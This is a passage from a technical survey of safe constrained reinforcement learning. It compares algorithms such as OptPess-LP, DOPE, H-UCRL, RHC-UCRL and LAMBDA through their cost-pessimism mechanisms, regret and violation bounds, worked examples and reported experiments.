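This first period is long in the ring. Suppose $\pi_0$ is the best policy for a fifth of the budget, so that $c_0=0.6$ and the halfway mark is 1.8. Moves and costs in the ring are deterministic, so the averages for each state and action are exact after one visit. The inflated cost still includes 19 radii at each of six steps, and the sum of these 114 radii must shrink to 1.2. The radius must therefore fall to about 0.0105, which takes at least 234,000 episodes. In each of these episodes the agent earns a reward of at most 1.8, a fifth of the best safe reward.

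After this period, the agent looks for the policy with the highest inflated reward $\bar r$ among those that pass the cost test. It works with $w_h(s,a)$, the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program:

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\sum_{h,s,a}w_h(s,a)\,\bar r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}w_h(s,a)\,\bar c_h(s,a)\le d,$$

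$$\sum_a w_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}\hat P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,w_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for }h>1.$$

The second line requires the probability of being in a state to match the probability of having moved there. At the first step, the known starting distribution fixes these probabilities. Dividing $w_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives the policy's probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The program has $|S||A|H$ variables, or 36 in the ring.

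This program lets the agent try actions it has never taken before, but only rarely. Such an action has a radius of 5.1 and an inflated cost of about 97, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. With 1.2 of the budget free, the agent can try it in about one episode out of 80. A rule that required every action to pass the test individually would never allow it.

### The size of the reward bonus

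The reward bonus has to make these rare trials attractive. Liu and colleagues use

$$\bar r=\hat r+\alpha_r\beta,\qquad \alpha_r=1+|S|H+\frac{4H(1+|S|H)}{d-c_0}.$$

The 1 allows for a reward estimate that is one radius too low, and $|S|H$ allows for transition errors that understate later rewards. An unconstrained learner would need only these two terms. The fraction compensates for pessimism about cost, by the same mixture argument as in bandits.

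Liu and colleagues trace each factor in the fraction separately in their proof. The factor $H$ is the largest reward an episode can yield, so it is the most the agent can lose by running $\pi_0$ instead of the best safe policy. The factor $1+|S|H$ is the number of radii in the cost margin. The 4 comes from two doublings. The first arises because the estimated cost may already be too high before the agent adds the margin, so inflated cost can exceed true cost by twice the margin. The second arises because $\pi_0$ may take up half of the slack, which leaves only half for the mixture.

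In the ring, the coefficient is $19+190=209$ radii, compared with 19 on the cost side. Halving the slack would raise the 209 to 399. Multiplying by $H$ also treats $\pi_0$ as if it earned no reward, so the bonus is no smaller when the base policy already performs well.

The mixture in the proof runs either $\pi_0$ or the best safe policy for a whole episode, while the linear program chooses actions at random at each step. But Altman's book on CMDPs shows that for any mixture of two policies, there is a policy that randomizes at each step and has the same expected rewards and costs.

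### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs stays within the budget, and its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}+\frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\{d-c_0,\,(d-c_0)^2\}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Safety follows directly from the inflated costs. For the regret, Liu and colleagues divide the loss into three sums.

One sum covers the episodes in which the agent can only run $\pi_0$. In each of these, the inflated cost of $\pi_0$ exceeds its true cost by at least half the slack $d-c_0$, so over $n$ such episodes the total excess is at least $n(d-c_0)/2$. But every run also provides data about $\pi_0$, so the total excess grows only like $\sqrt n$. Together, these two bounds limit $n$. If the slack is below 1, the limit is of order $H^4|S|^3|A|/(d-c_0)^2$.

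Once other policies are available, the proof subtracts the inflated reward of the policy the agent chooses from the true reward of the best safe policy. The bonus ensures that the inflated reward is at least as high, so the sum of these differences is never positive.

The remaining sum is the difference between the inflated and true rewards of the policies the agent runs, and it produces the $\sqrt K$ term. The agent collects data along the paths these policies take, so the difference shrinks there even if the model stays wrong elsewhere. Since the bonus is part of the difference, the slack appears in the denominator.

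The theorem assumes that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, apart from independent noise without heavy tails, and that every episode's starting state is drawn from the same known distribution. The safety proof needs only an upper bound on $c_0$ that is below the budget, not its exact value. A looser bound leaves less slack, so the agent would follow $\pi_0$ for longer and need a larger bonus.

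The safe policy itself is harder to do without, because the agent has nothing else it can safely run at the start. But Bura and colleagues point out that the agent cannot explore with this policy alone, since the policy may never visit some of the states and actions the agent needs to learn about.

### Bounded violation without a safe policy

Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows that a policy with cost $c_0$ exists but does not know which policy it is. The agent has nothing safe to run at first, so the algorithm permits some violation. When it plans, it subtracts $(1+|S|H)\beta$ from each estimated cost and adds the same amount to each estimated reward. Pessimism enters through the budget, which the algorithm lowers to $d-\varepsilon_k$ in episode $k$, with

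$$\varepsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{|S|^3|A|}\;\frac{\ln(k/\delta')+1}{\sqrt{k\ln(k/\delta')}},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{16|S|^2|A|H}.$$

The algorithm enforces this tighter budget with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k$. It chooses the policy that maximises optimistic reward minus $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times optimistic cost, where $\eta_k=(d-c_0)H\sqrt k$. It then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\tilde J_c(\pi_k)+\varepsilon_k-d\,\big]_+ .$$

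Here $\tilde J_c$ is the optimistic cost estimate, with negative totals set to zero. For a fixed multiplier, the problem is ordinary reward maximisation, which the agent can solve backward from the last step without a linear program.

The margin $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks slowly enough to outweigh the optimism about cost. Let $B = H^2\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K\ln(K/\delta')}$. Over $K$ episodes, the optimistic estimates understate the true costs by at most about $8B$ in total, while the margins add up to about $10B$. The difference also covers the growth of the multiplier, so the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$.

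That constant can be very large. The proof's argument applies only once $\varepsilon_k$ is below half the slack, because before then the tightened problem may have no solution. For the ring, with $c_0=0.6$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives about 38 million episodes before this happens. Until then, the proof allows for the largest possible excess, 3 units of cost, in every episode. Actual violations would probably be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish this.

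The leading regret term is the same as for OptPess-LP, although the reward bonus here does not depend on the slack. The same margin applies to every policy, so it does not penalise unfamiliar actions more than familiar ones, and the agent needs no extra bonus to offset it. Slack still matters because a tighter budget reduces the reward a policy can earn, by at most $\varepsilon_kH/(d-c_0)$ per episode.

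Safe PSRL (January 2023) replaces the optimistic bound with posterior sampling. Before each episode, the agent draws one model from its Bayesian posterior and plans as if that model were true. If a state might be rewarding, some draws will make it look rewarding, and the agent will go there without a separate bonus. But a draw can also underestimate the reward, so regret guarantees for posterior sampling usually hold on average over the prior rather than for every environment.

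An agent that plans with a plain sample still needs some form of pessimism about cost, because a policy that uses the whole budget in the sampled model could easily exceed it in reality. A uniform margin is easier to combine with sampling than OptPess-LP's inflated costs, because the inflated costs require a bonus of 209 radii in the ring, and a sampled reward would almost never be that far above the average.

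### DOPE: optimism about transitions as well

Liu and colleagues published no experiments with OptPess-LP. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, they found that it chose the base policy for long stretches, so its regret grew linearly. They concluded that its optimism about reward was too weak to offset its pessimism about cost. Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps the reward bonus and the inflated cost but also searches for favourable transitions, as OptCMDP does.

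DOPE runs the base policy for a fixed number of episodes $K_0$. From then on it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{P'\in\mathcal{P}_k}J_{\bar r}(\pi,P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar c}(\pi,P')\le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains the transition models within the error bands. Written for a reward to be maximised, its estimates are

$$\bar r=\hat r+\frac{3H}{d-c_0}\,\beta+\frac{H^2}{d-c_0}\sum_{s'}\beta^P(s'),\qquad \bar c=\hat c+\beta+H\sum_{s'}\beta^P(s').$$

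The radius $\beta$ applies to rewards and costs, with a slightly different logarithm from before. Each transition probability $\hat p$ has its own radius,

$$\beta^P=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat p(1-\hat p)L}{N}}+\frac{14L}{3N},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits and $L$ is another logarithmic term. The square root disappears when $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, so the band narrows quickly where transitions are predictable.

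The agent uses the same $P'$ for reward and cost, so it can choose transitions that make a policy look less costly than it is. The penalty $H\sum\beta^P$ keeps the agent from accepting an unsafe policy as a result. Each probability in the chosen model can differ from the true one by up to two radii, but the differences sum to zero, so switching to the true model raises expected cost by at most the penalty. Bura and colleagues' proof allows for a difference of only one radius, which is too small in general, but its conclusion still holds because the differences sum to zero. A policy is therefore safe if it passes the cost test under at least one plausible transition model. This lets the agent certify at least as many policies as it could with the average estimates alone.

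With high probability, DOPE never violates the constraint, and its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3|S|}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|A|K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, which improves on OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$. The initial period $K_0$ is of order $|S|^2|A|H^4/(d-c_0)^2$. Bura and colleagues also show that, after this period, the certified set includes a policy that visits every state and action that the best safe policy visits, so the agent is not confined to the base policy.

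| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Required in advance | Regret, up to logarithms | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | optimistic | no safe policy | $H^2\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert K}$ | same order as regret |
| OptPess-LP | inflated estimates | safe policy and its cost | $\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert K}$ | zero |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | optimistic, with a tighter budget | cost of some strictly safe policy | $\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert K}$ | bounded |
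| DOPE | inflated estimates, favourable transitions | safe policy and its cost | $\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert K}$ | zero |

The regret column shows only the terms that grow with $K$. The zeros and the constant bound hold with high probability. Avoiding violation makes DOPE's regret bound $H/(d-c_0)$ times as large as OptCMDP's, a factor of 2.5 in the ring. DOPE also needs a larger linear program, because its variables specify the next state as well as the current state and action.

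### The experiments

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP in the ring and two other environments, averaging the results over 20 random runs. In the ring they also tested two variants of AlwaysSafe, a 2021 method by Simão, Jansen and Spaan that uses a heuristic to tighten the constraint. AlwaysSafe needs an environment whose safety-related features can be separated from the rest, so it did not apply to the other two environments.

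One of these environments models video streaming from a wireless base station. The state is the number of packets in a buffer that holds up to 20. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The agent aims to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The environment has 21 states, two actions and ten steps, so OptPess-LP's program has 420 variables and DOPE's has 8,820.

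The other environment is a shop that can store six items and decides each day for a week how many to buy. An order costs 4 units plus 2 per item, and each stored item costs 1 unit per day. Each day's cost is rescaled to at most 1, and the agent tries to maximise revenue while keeping the week's total rescaled cost below 3.5. The published demand distribution lists only five probabilities for seven possible levels of demand, and these sum to 0.8, so anyone repeating the test would have to rely on the released code.

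The pattern was similar in all three environments. OptCMDP had low regret but exceeded the budget. OptPess-LP stayed within the budget, but its regret was high and slow to level off, and in the shop it never reached $\sqrt K$ growth within the run. DOPE also stayed within the budget, and its regret grew linearly at first, then slowed to roughly $\sqrt K$ growth. AlwaysSafe was safe in the ring but did not achieve $\sqrt K$ regret. These safety results concern expected cost. Bura and colleagues warn that a system could still enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which might be unacceptable in settings such as a power grid.

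Less conservative base policies gave DOPE modestly lower regret. The regret bound, however, gets worse as the base policy becomes less conservative, because a higher cost leaves less slack. The bound does not include the reward that the base policy earns, which is usually higher when the policy is less conservative. The paper is inconsistent about which base policy it used in the main comparison. The main text describes a policy designed for 20% of the budget, while an appendix gives 10% for the ring and the streaming problem. DOPE and OptPess-LP used the same base policy, so the discrepancy does not favour either.

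DOPE works better than OptPess-LP in these environments, but the comparison does not show that optimism about transitions is the reason. DOPE also has narrower error bands, and the experiments do not test the two changes separately. In the ring, under the same assumptions that gave 234,000 episodes for OptPess-LP, the base policy passes DOPE's cost test after about 6,000, even without optimism about transitions. Part of the gap arises because DOPE lets the base policy use all of the slack, while OptPess-LP requires half to be free. Most of it comes from the transition bands, which narrow much faster when moves are deterministic.

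## Hallucinated control: choosing the dynamics within the error bounds

OptPess-LP and DOPE depend on counting how often the agent has visited each state. Counting doesn't work for a robot arm or a car, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. The agent instead needs a confidence set of possible dynamics functions, and an optimistic agent must find the most favourable of the infinitely many functions in that set.

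In 2020, Curi and colleagues made this search practical with H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning). Any function inside the band has the form

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),\qquad -1\le\eta\le 1,$$

with $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$ as in the definition of the confidence set. At $\eta=0$ the next state is the predicted one, and at $\eta=\pm1$ it lies at the edge of the band. If the state has several coordinates, $\eta$ has a separate value for each. Choosing a function is therefore the same as choosing $\eta$ in every situation. The simulation adds the environment's random noise afterwards, and $\eta$ has no control over it.

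The agent chooses $\eta$ together with its policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\eta}\;J_r(\pi,\;\mu+\beta\sigma\eta).$$

Both searches maximize reward, so an ordinary planner can combine them by treating $\eta$ as additional controls. Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 6 real controls and 17 state coordinates, so the planner works with 23 controls. Using the extra ones carries no penalty, and they exist only in simulation, which is why Curi and colleagues call them hallucinated. As data accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks and these controls lose their effect.

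### The algorithm and its guarantee

After each episode, the agent refits its model, which in most of the experiments is an ensemble of five neural networks. It then uses simulated experience to train one network for $\pi$, another for $\eta$ and a critic that estimates future reward. During the next episode, it plans a short way ahead at every step, starting from the actions that the two networks suggest. It uses the critic to estimate the reward after the plan ends. It optimises the real and hallucinated actions together but executes only the real one. Replanning from the true state at each step corrects some of the model's errors, but Curi and colleagues note that it is too slow for real-time control.

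For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that with high probability

$$\text{Regret}(K)=O\Big(L_\sigma^{H}\,\beta_K^{H}\,\sqrt{K H^3 I_K}\Big).$$

Here $L_\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma$, and $I_K$ is the largest sum of squared uncertainties possible over $K$ episodes. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated and that the dynamics, policy and reward are Lipschitz continuous. For Gaussian processes with common settings, $I_K$ grows slowly enough for the average regret per episode to approach zero. Curi and colleagues do not prove this for neural networks.

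The exponent $H$ arises because errors can compound. Once the imagined state differs from the true one, the model's next prediction starts from the wrong state, and the error can grow by a constant factor at every step. A factor of only 1.1 multiplies an initial error by more than $10^{16}$ over 400 steps. The theorem shows that the agent eventually learns, but when episodes are long it gives no useful estimate of how many the agent needs. An earlier algorithm, GP-UCRL by Chowdhury and Gopalan, avoids the exponential factor, but it requires knowing in advance how smooth the value function is, and nobody can carry out its search in practice. Curi and colleagues accept the factor in exchange for an algorithm that people can run.

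### What optimism added in the experiments

In their main experiment, Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with a greedy agent, which averages over the plausible models, and with posterior sampling, which draws one model per episode. Each agent had to swing a hanging pendulum upright within a 400-step episode. It earned reward only when the pendulum was nearly upright and moving slowly, and it was penalized for using the motor, so small movements scored worse than doing nothing, which scored zero.

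With no action penalty, all three methods learned the swing-up. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only in some runs, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. The expected reward of a swing-up, averaged over the plausible models, was too small to justify the penalty, so the greedy agent left the motor off and learned nothing more.

This penalty resembles a safety cost with a fixed weight, except that it depends on the real action, which $\eta$ cannot change. H-UCRL therefore incurs the full penalty even in its most optimistic simulation. A collision cost depends instead on where the robot ends up, which $\eta$ does control.

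The benefit of optimism varied with the task. On Half-Cheetah, over 250 episodes of 1,000 steps, H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty weight, including zero. In two robot-arm tasks where the reward rose steadily as the arm approached its goal, all methods did equally well. When one of these tasks gave a reward only near the goal, H-UCRL did better again. These simulations measured only reward, so they provide no evidence about safety.

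H-UCRL outperforms posterior sampling partly because it can choose a different point in the band at every step. On the pendulum, after one episode of data, its simulations always included a successful swing-up, while none of the five networks alone allowed one. If $B$ networks vary enough to cover the possible outcomes of one step, covering every combination of outcomes over $H$ steps would take $B^H$ networks.

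But some of these combinations may be physically impossible. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, tested H-UCRL on a task in which a robot must visit as many valuable places as it can. H-UCRL did not reach the best performance within 200,000 steps, even when it was given the true reward function. They suggest that the agent may have pursued high-reward states that it could not reach. Their own method, HOT-GP, learned faster. It draws an optimistic reward and then computes the model's expected next state given that reward. However, H-UCRL's poor result may partly reflect a weaker search, because the version they describe draws values of $\eta$ at random and keeps the best, instead of training a network to choose them.

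### Separate controls for reward and cost

Suppose a robot considers an action with a predicted next position of 2.0, with $\sigma=0.3$ and $\beta=2$. Ignoring random noise, the plausible positions run from 1.4 to 2.6. A goal above 2.5 gives a reward of 1, and a hazard below 1.5 adds a cost of 1. The safety constraint is a cost budget of $d=0.1$.

Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost require a separate hallucinated control for each:

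$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\eta_r}\;J_r(\pi,\;\mu+\beta\sigma\eta_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\eta_c}\;J_c(\pi,\;\mu+\beta\sigma\eta_c)\le d.$$

The reward control is $+1$, which puts the robot at 2.6, inside the goal. The cost control is $-1$, which puts it at 1.4, inside the hazard. The robot cannot end up in both places, but both upper bounds hold wherever it lands, so the calculation is still sound. Since the worst-case cost is ten times the budget, a policy that otherwise incurs no cost may take this action in at most one episode out of ten.

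The two simulations continue from different positions, with the same policy acting in both. If the robot tries to hold still and the band stays equally wide, the extreme positions are 0.8 and 3.2 after two steps and $-4$ and 8 after ten. This exaggeration encourages exploration when it applies to reward, but it can rule out almost every policy when it applies to cost and episodes are long.

A narrower band can exclude the goal as well as the hazard. If the prediction stays at 2.0, both are out of range once $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.25. The action becomes both safe and promising only if the prediction also moves. For example, a prediction of 2.2 with $\sigma=0.2$ gives a range of 1.8 to 2.6, which includes part of the goal and none of the hazard. The robot has to get the necessary data from other actions or from the rare trials that its budget allows.

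The cost control is also harder to compute. In H-UCRL, the policy and the hallucinated control are both chosen to raise reward, so one planner can optimise them together. Here the policy is chosen to lower cost and $\eta_c$ to raise it, so the algorithm has to solve a game between them. If the algorithm misses a bad value of $\eta_c$, the agent may accept an unsafe policy. Checking only the edges of the band can miss such a value. If the hazard lay between 1.9 and 2.1, for example, both edges would be safe and the predicted position would be the worst outcome.

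### Why a single control becomes optimistic about cost

It is tempting to avoid the game by giving cost a weight $\lambda$ and using one control for everything:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\eta}\;\big[J_r(\pi,\;\mu+\beta\sigma\eta)-\lambda\,J_c(\pi,\;\mu+\beta\sigma\eta)\big].$$

An ordinary planner can solve this problem, but the constraint no longer protects the robot.

| Value of $\eta$ | Imagined position | Reward minus weighted cost |
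|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1.4 | $-\lambda$ |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

The best choice is $\eta=1$ for every $\lambda\ge0$. A larger weight $\lambda$ only strengthens the incentive to choose dynamics in which the robot misses the hazard. If the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ based on the simulated cost, it lowers $\lambda$ because that cost is zero. The robot then takes the action even though it may actually land at 1.4.

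The same thing happens when the goal and the hazard lie on the same side. If the hazard began at 2.55, a single control could put the predicted position at 2.52, which reaches the goal and just misses the hazard. A separate cost control would put it at 2.6. In general, as $\lambda$ grows, the single control moves toward the model with the lowest plausible cost, which a cautious agent should not rely on. Making $\eta$ minimise the combined score instead would make the agent pessimistic about reward as well as cost, and it would lose its reason to explore.

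An algorithm can still share one model between reward and cost if it protects the constraint in another way. DOPE adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost. *ActSafe* (2024) restricts the agent to a safe set of policies before applying any optimism. During its expansion phase, it chooses a policy from this set and a model from within the error bounds that together maximize the total uncertainty along the imagined path. The optimistic model then affects where the agent explores but cannot add an unsafe policy to the set.

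*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies hallucinated control to large populations of agents. It adds the safety constraint to the objective as a logarithmic barrier, a term that falls toward negative infinity as a policy approaches the edge of what the constraint allows. A barrier evaluated in an optimistic simulation would have the same weakness as the weighted cost, so safety has to come from a margin for model error. To convert an error in the predicted state into this margin, a designer needs a bound on how fast the safety function can change, which the algorithm takes as an input.

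### RH-UCRL: pessimism about an adversary

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) also used two hallucinated controls, but for a different purpose. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, trains an agent to perform well under the worst disturbance an adversary can produce. For a car's braking system, the adversary might control how slippery the road is. The problem has a reward but no separate cost or budget.

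With $\bar\pi$ for the adversary's policy, the algorithm computes an optimistic reward estimate $J^{o}$ and a pessimistic one $J^{p}$, each with its own $\eta$. In episode $k$ it selects

$$\pi_k\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}J^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad \bar\pi_k\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}J^{p}(\pi_k,\bar\pi).$$

It then runs both policies on the real system. If the adversary has only one policy available, RH-UCRL reduces to H-UCRL.

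Pessimism here has almost the opposite effect from pessimism about cost. It makes the adversary explore, so the agent encounters more of the conditions in which it might fail. In the braking example, the algorithm tests the car on the surfaces where it predicts the worst performance. This is useful on a test track, but it doesn't limit harm during training. The algorithm chooses a policy cautiously only at the end, when it returns the one with the highest pessimistic estimate among those it has tried.

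The experiments used six simulated robots. After training, the researchers froze each agent's policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On the pendulum-balancing task, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood the new adversary. A variant whose adversary used average estimates instead of pessimistic ones learned to balance during training but failed this test, which supports the view that the adversary needs to explore too.

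### RHC-UCRL: a constraint with optimism about safety

In April 2026, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, extended RH-UCRL with a safety constraint. Their example is a car that merges into a busy lane, where other drivers may speed up or refuse to yield. They require a safety score to stay above a threshold. In terms of cost and budget, the problem is

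$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\bar\pi}J_c(\pi,\bar\pi)\le d.$$

The disturbance that reduces reward the most may differ from the one that causes the most cost, and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier cannot handle this with a single adversary. Suppose a policy faces two possible disturbances, with a cost budget of $d=0.1$ and a multiplier of $\lambda=100$. A traffic jam results in a reward of 4 and no cost, while an aggressive driver results in a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.08. The policy is safe in both cases, and its worst-case reward is 4. The Lagrangian score $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$ is 14 for the jam and 12 for the aggressive driver, so an adversary that minimises this score chooses the driver. It misses the jam's lower reward because unused budget raises the score.

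Ganguly and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with a rectified penalty, which applies only when cost exceeds the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi,\bar\pi)-d\big]_+\Big].$$

In the example, the scores are now 4 and 10, so the adversary chooses the traffic jam. If a policy is safe against every disturbance, its score equals its worst-case reward. If some disturbance makes it unsafe, a large fixed $\lambda$ heavily penalizes the violation.

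But the agent does not know the true reward and cost, so RHC-UCRL chooses the policy using optimistic estimates of both, which are the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost. In the earlier example, the lowest plausible cost is zero, so the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$, and the robot takes the action that may lead into the hazard. The algorithm uses pessimistic estimates only to choose the adversary for the episode, which makes the test harsher without making the policy more cautious. The implementation also trains a single optimistic $\eta$ for the agent, using one critic.

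The algorithm therefore cannot guarantee safety in every episode, and the theorem limits total violation instead. The bounds are

$$\text{Regret}(K)=O\Big((L_r+\lambda L_u)\,C^H\beta_K^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{K\Gamma_K}\Big),$$

$$\text{Violation}(K)=O\Big(L_u\,(1+\alpha)\,C^H\beta_K^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{K\Gamma_K}\Big).$$

Here $L_r$ and $L_u$ limit how fast the reward and the safety score can change, and $\Gamma_K$ measures total uncertainty, as $I_K$ does for H-UCRL. The constant $C$ combines similar limits for the dynamics, the error band and both policies. It is greater than 1, so $C^H$ grows exponentially with episode length, and the bounds are as uninformative for long episodes as H-UCRL's.

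The violation bound can grow faster than $\sqrt K$ because $\alpha$ is not a constant. A fixed penalty lets the agent accept a small violation in return for enough reward, and the proof allows for an excess proportional to $1/\lambda$ in every episode. Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda=K^\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. The allowed excess then adds up to order $K^{1-\kappa}$, while the factor $\lambda$ raises the regret bound to order $K^{1/2+\kappa}$, ignoring more slowly growing terms. At $\kappa=1/4$ both are of order $K^{3/4}$, about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt K$. Average regret and average violation per episode still approach zero.

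The total does not let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but it counts cost only under the adversary the algorithm chose for each episode. A policy that would exceed the budget only under other disturbances adds nothing to the total, even though the original constraint covers every disturbance.

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL against RH-UCRL in two small simulations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbs their speeds. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a budget of 30 per episode. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the budget. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the budget after about 1,000 episodes. In the other simulation, the agent keeps a pendulum upright, with a cost of 1 for each step its height is below 0.7. RHC-UCRL again kept its cost within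 the limit, while RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained unsafe.

These results show that the penalty has an effect, since RH-UCRL has no cost term, but the comparison includes no agent that is pessimistic about cost, so it does not establish that optimism about safety is harmless. CartPole is also a lenient test of safety early in training, because an episode ends when the pole falls. An unskilled agent therefore has little time to accumulate distance from the centre, which may be why even RH-UCRL stayed within the budget at first. Ganguly and colleagues leave it to future work to reduce the violation bound to zero while keeping regret sublinear.

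## LAMBDA: sampling a Bayesian world model learned from images

Hallucinated control shifts each coordinate of the state within an error band, so the agent must already know what the coordinates are. A robot with only a camera doesn't know them, because none of the 12,288 numbers in a three-colour image of 64 by 64 pixels directly gives its speed or its distance from an obstacle. In 2022, As and colleagues brought optimism about reward and pessimism about cost to this setting with LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent). LAMBDA learns a compact world model from images and draws five versions of it from an approximate posterior. It then judges its policy by the highest reward and the highest cost that the five versions predict.

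### From images to simulated experience

LAMBDA's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. One network combines each new image with a memory of earlier images and actions to produce a latent state, a short list of numbers that stands in for the true state. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, so the agent can simulate many steps ahead without receiving or generating images. Other networks predict the reward and the cost from the latent state.

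In the test environments, the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, so the cost network only has to classify steps as safe or unsafe. Unsafe steps become rare as the agent improves, so As and colleagues give them extra weight in training. This weighting also makes the cost estimates more pessimistic. If unsafe steps counted ten times as much as safe ones, a network that fitted the weighted data perfectly would estimate a true 1% risk at about 9%.

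To represent epistemic uncertainty, LAMBDA uses SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), a method that Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed for neural networks in general. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data, so the weights keep moving around a good solution instead of settling on it. SWAG records them at intervals and fits a normal distribution to the records. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), a paper on models of the forces between atoms, gives the distribution as

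$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\Big(\bar\theta,\;\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\Big),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\text{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2}-\bar\theta^2\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights and a bar denotes an average over the records. The diagonal part measures how much each weight varied on its own. The low-rank part comes from the most recent records and shows which weights moved together.

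Engineers usually apply SWAG at the end of training on a fixed dataset. LAMBDA's data change as the agent learns, so it updates the averages every 200 training steps and gradually discounts old records, which provides a posterior early in training. LAMBDA uses SWAG because it takes less memory and computation than an ensemble of large world models. But the sampled models all lie near a single solution, while separately trained networks can end up at different ones.

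For each update, LAMBDA takes 32 stored sequences of 50 steps and uses all 1,600 states in them as starting points. Each of the five sampled models simulates 15 steps from every starting point under the current policy. LAMBDA performs 100 updates after each real episode, which adds up to 12 million simulated steps. A million real steps with the simplest robot correspond to about half an hour of operation, but the computation for them took about 18 hours on one graphics card.

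The robot repeats each action twice, so 15 simulated steps cover only 30 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Critics estimate what comes afterwards. For cost, the estimate at simulated step $t$ is

$$V_t=c_t+0.995\,\big[\,0.05\,v_c(s_{t+1})+0.95\,V_{t+1}\big],$$

where $v_c$ is the cost critic, which also supplies the value at the last step. The estimate for reward has the same form, with a discount factor of 0.99.

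### Five models, two maxima

Searching over all plausible models is intractable, so LAMBDA samples them instead. As and colleagues describe the steps in their slides on the method. The agent draws five models, simulates a trajectory with each, and adds up the estimated rewards and costs along it. It then keeps the largest total for reward and, separately, the largest for cost.

Suppose that the budget is $d=25$ and the five models give these invented estimates for one policy:

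| Sampled model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 17 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 19 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 27 |

LAMBDA takes the reward of 19 from model 4 and the cost of 31 from model 2, so it treats the policy as promising but over budget. An agent that averaged the models would expect a reward of 15.4 and a cost of 22.8 and consider the policy safe. An agent that used the model with the highest reward for both quantities would also consider it safe, since model 4 predicts the lowest cost.

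The published pseudocode selects a model separately for each starting point. Model 2 may therefore supply the cost near one obstacle and model 5 near another, which makes the combined estimate more extreme than the estimate from any one of the five models.

### Enforcing the budget

LAMBDA enforces the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term to the ordinary multiplier method. Let $\Delta$ be the largest cost estimate minus the budget, and let $\rho_k$ be a penalty coefficient that does not decrease during training. The policy maximises the largest reward estimate minus the penalty

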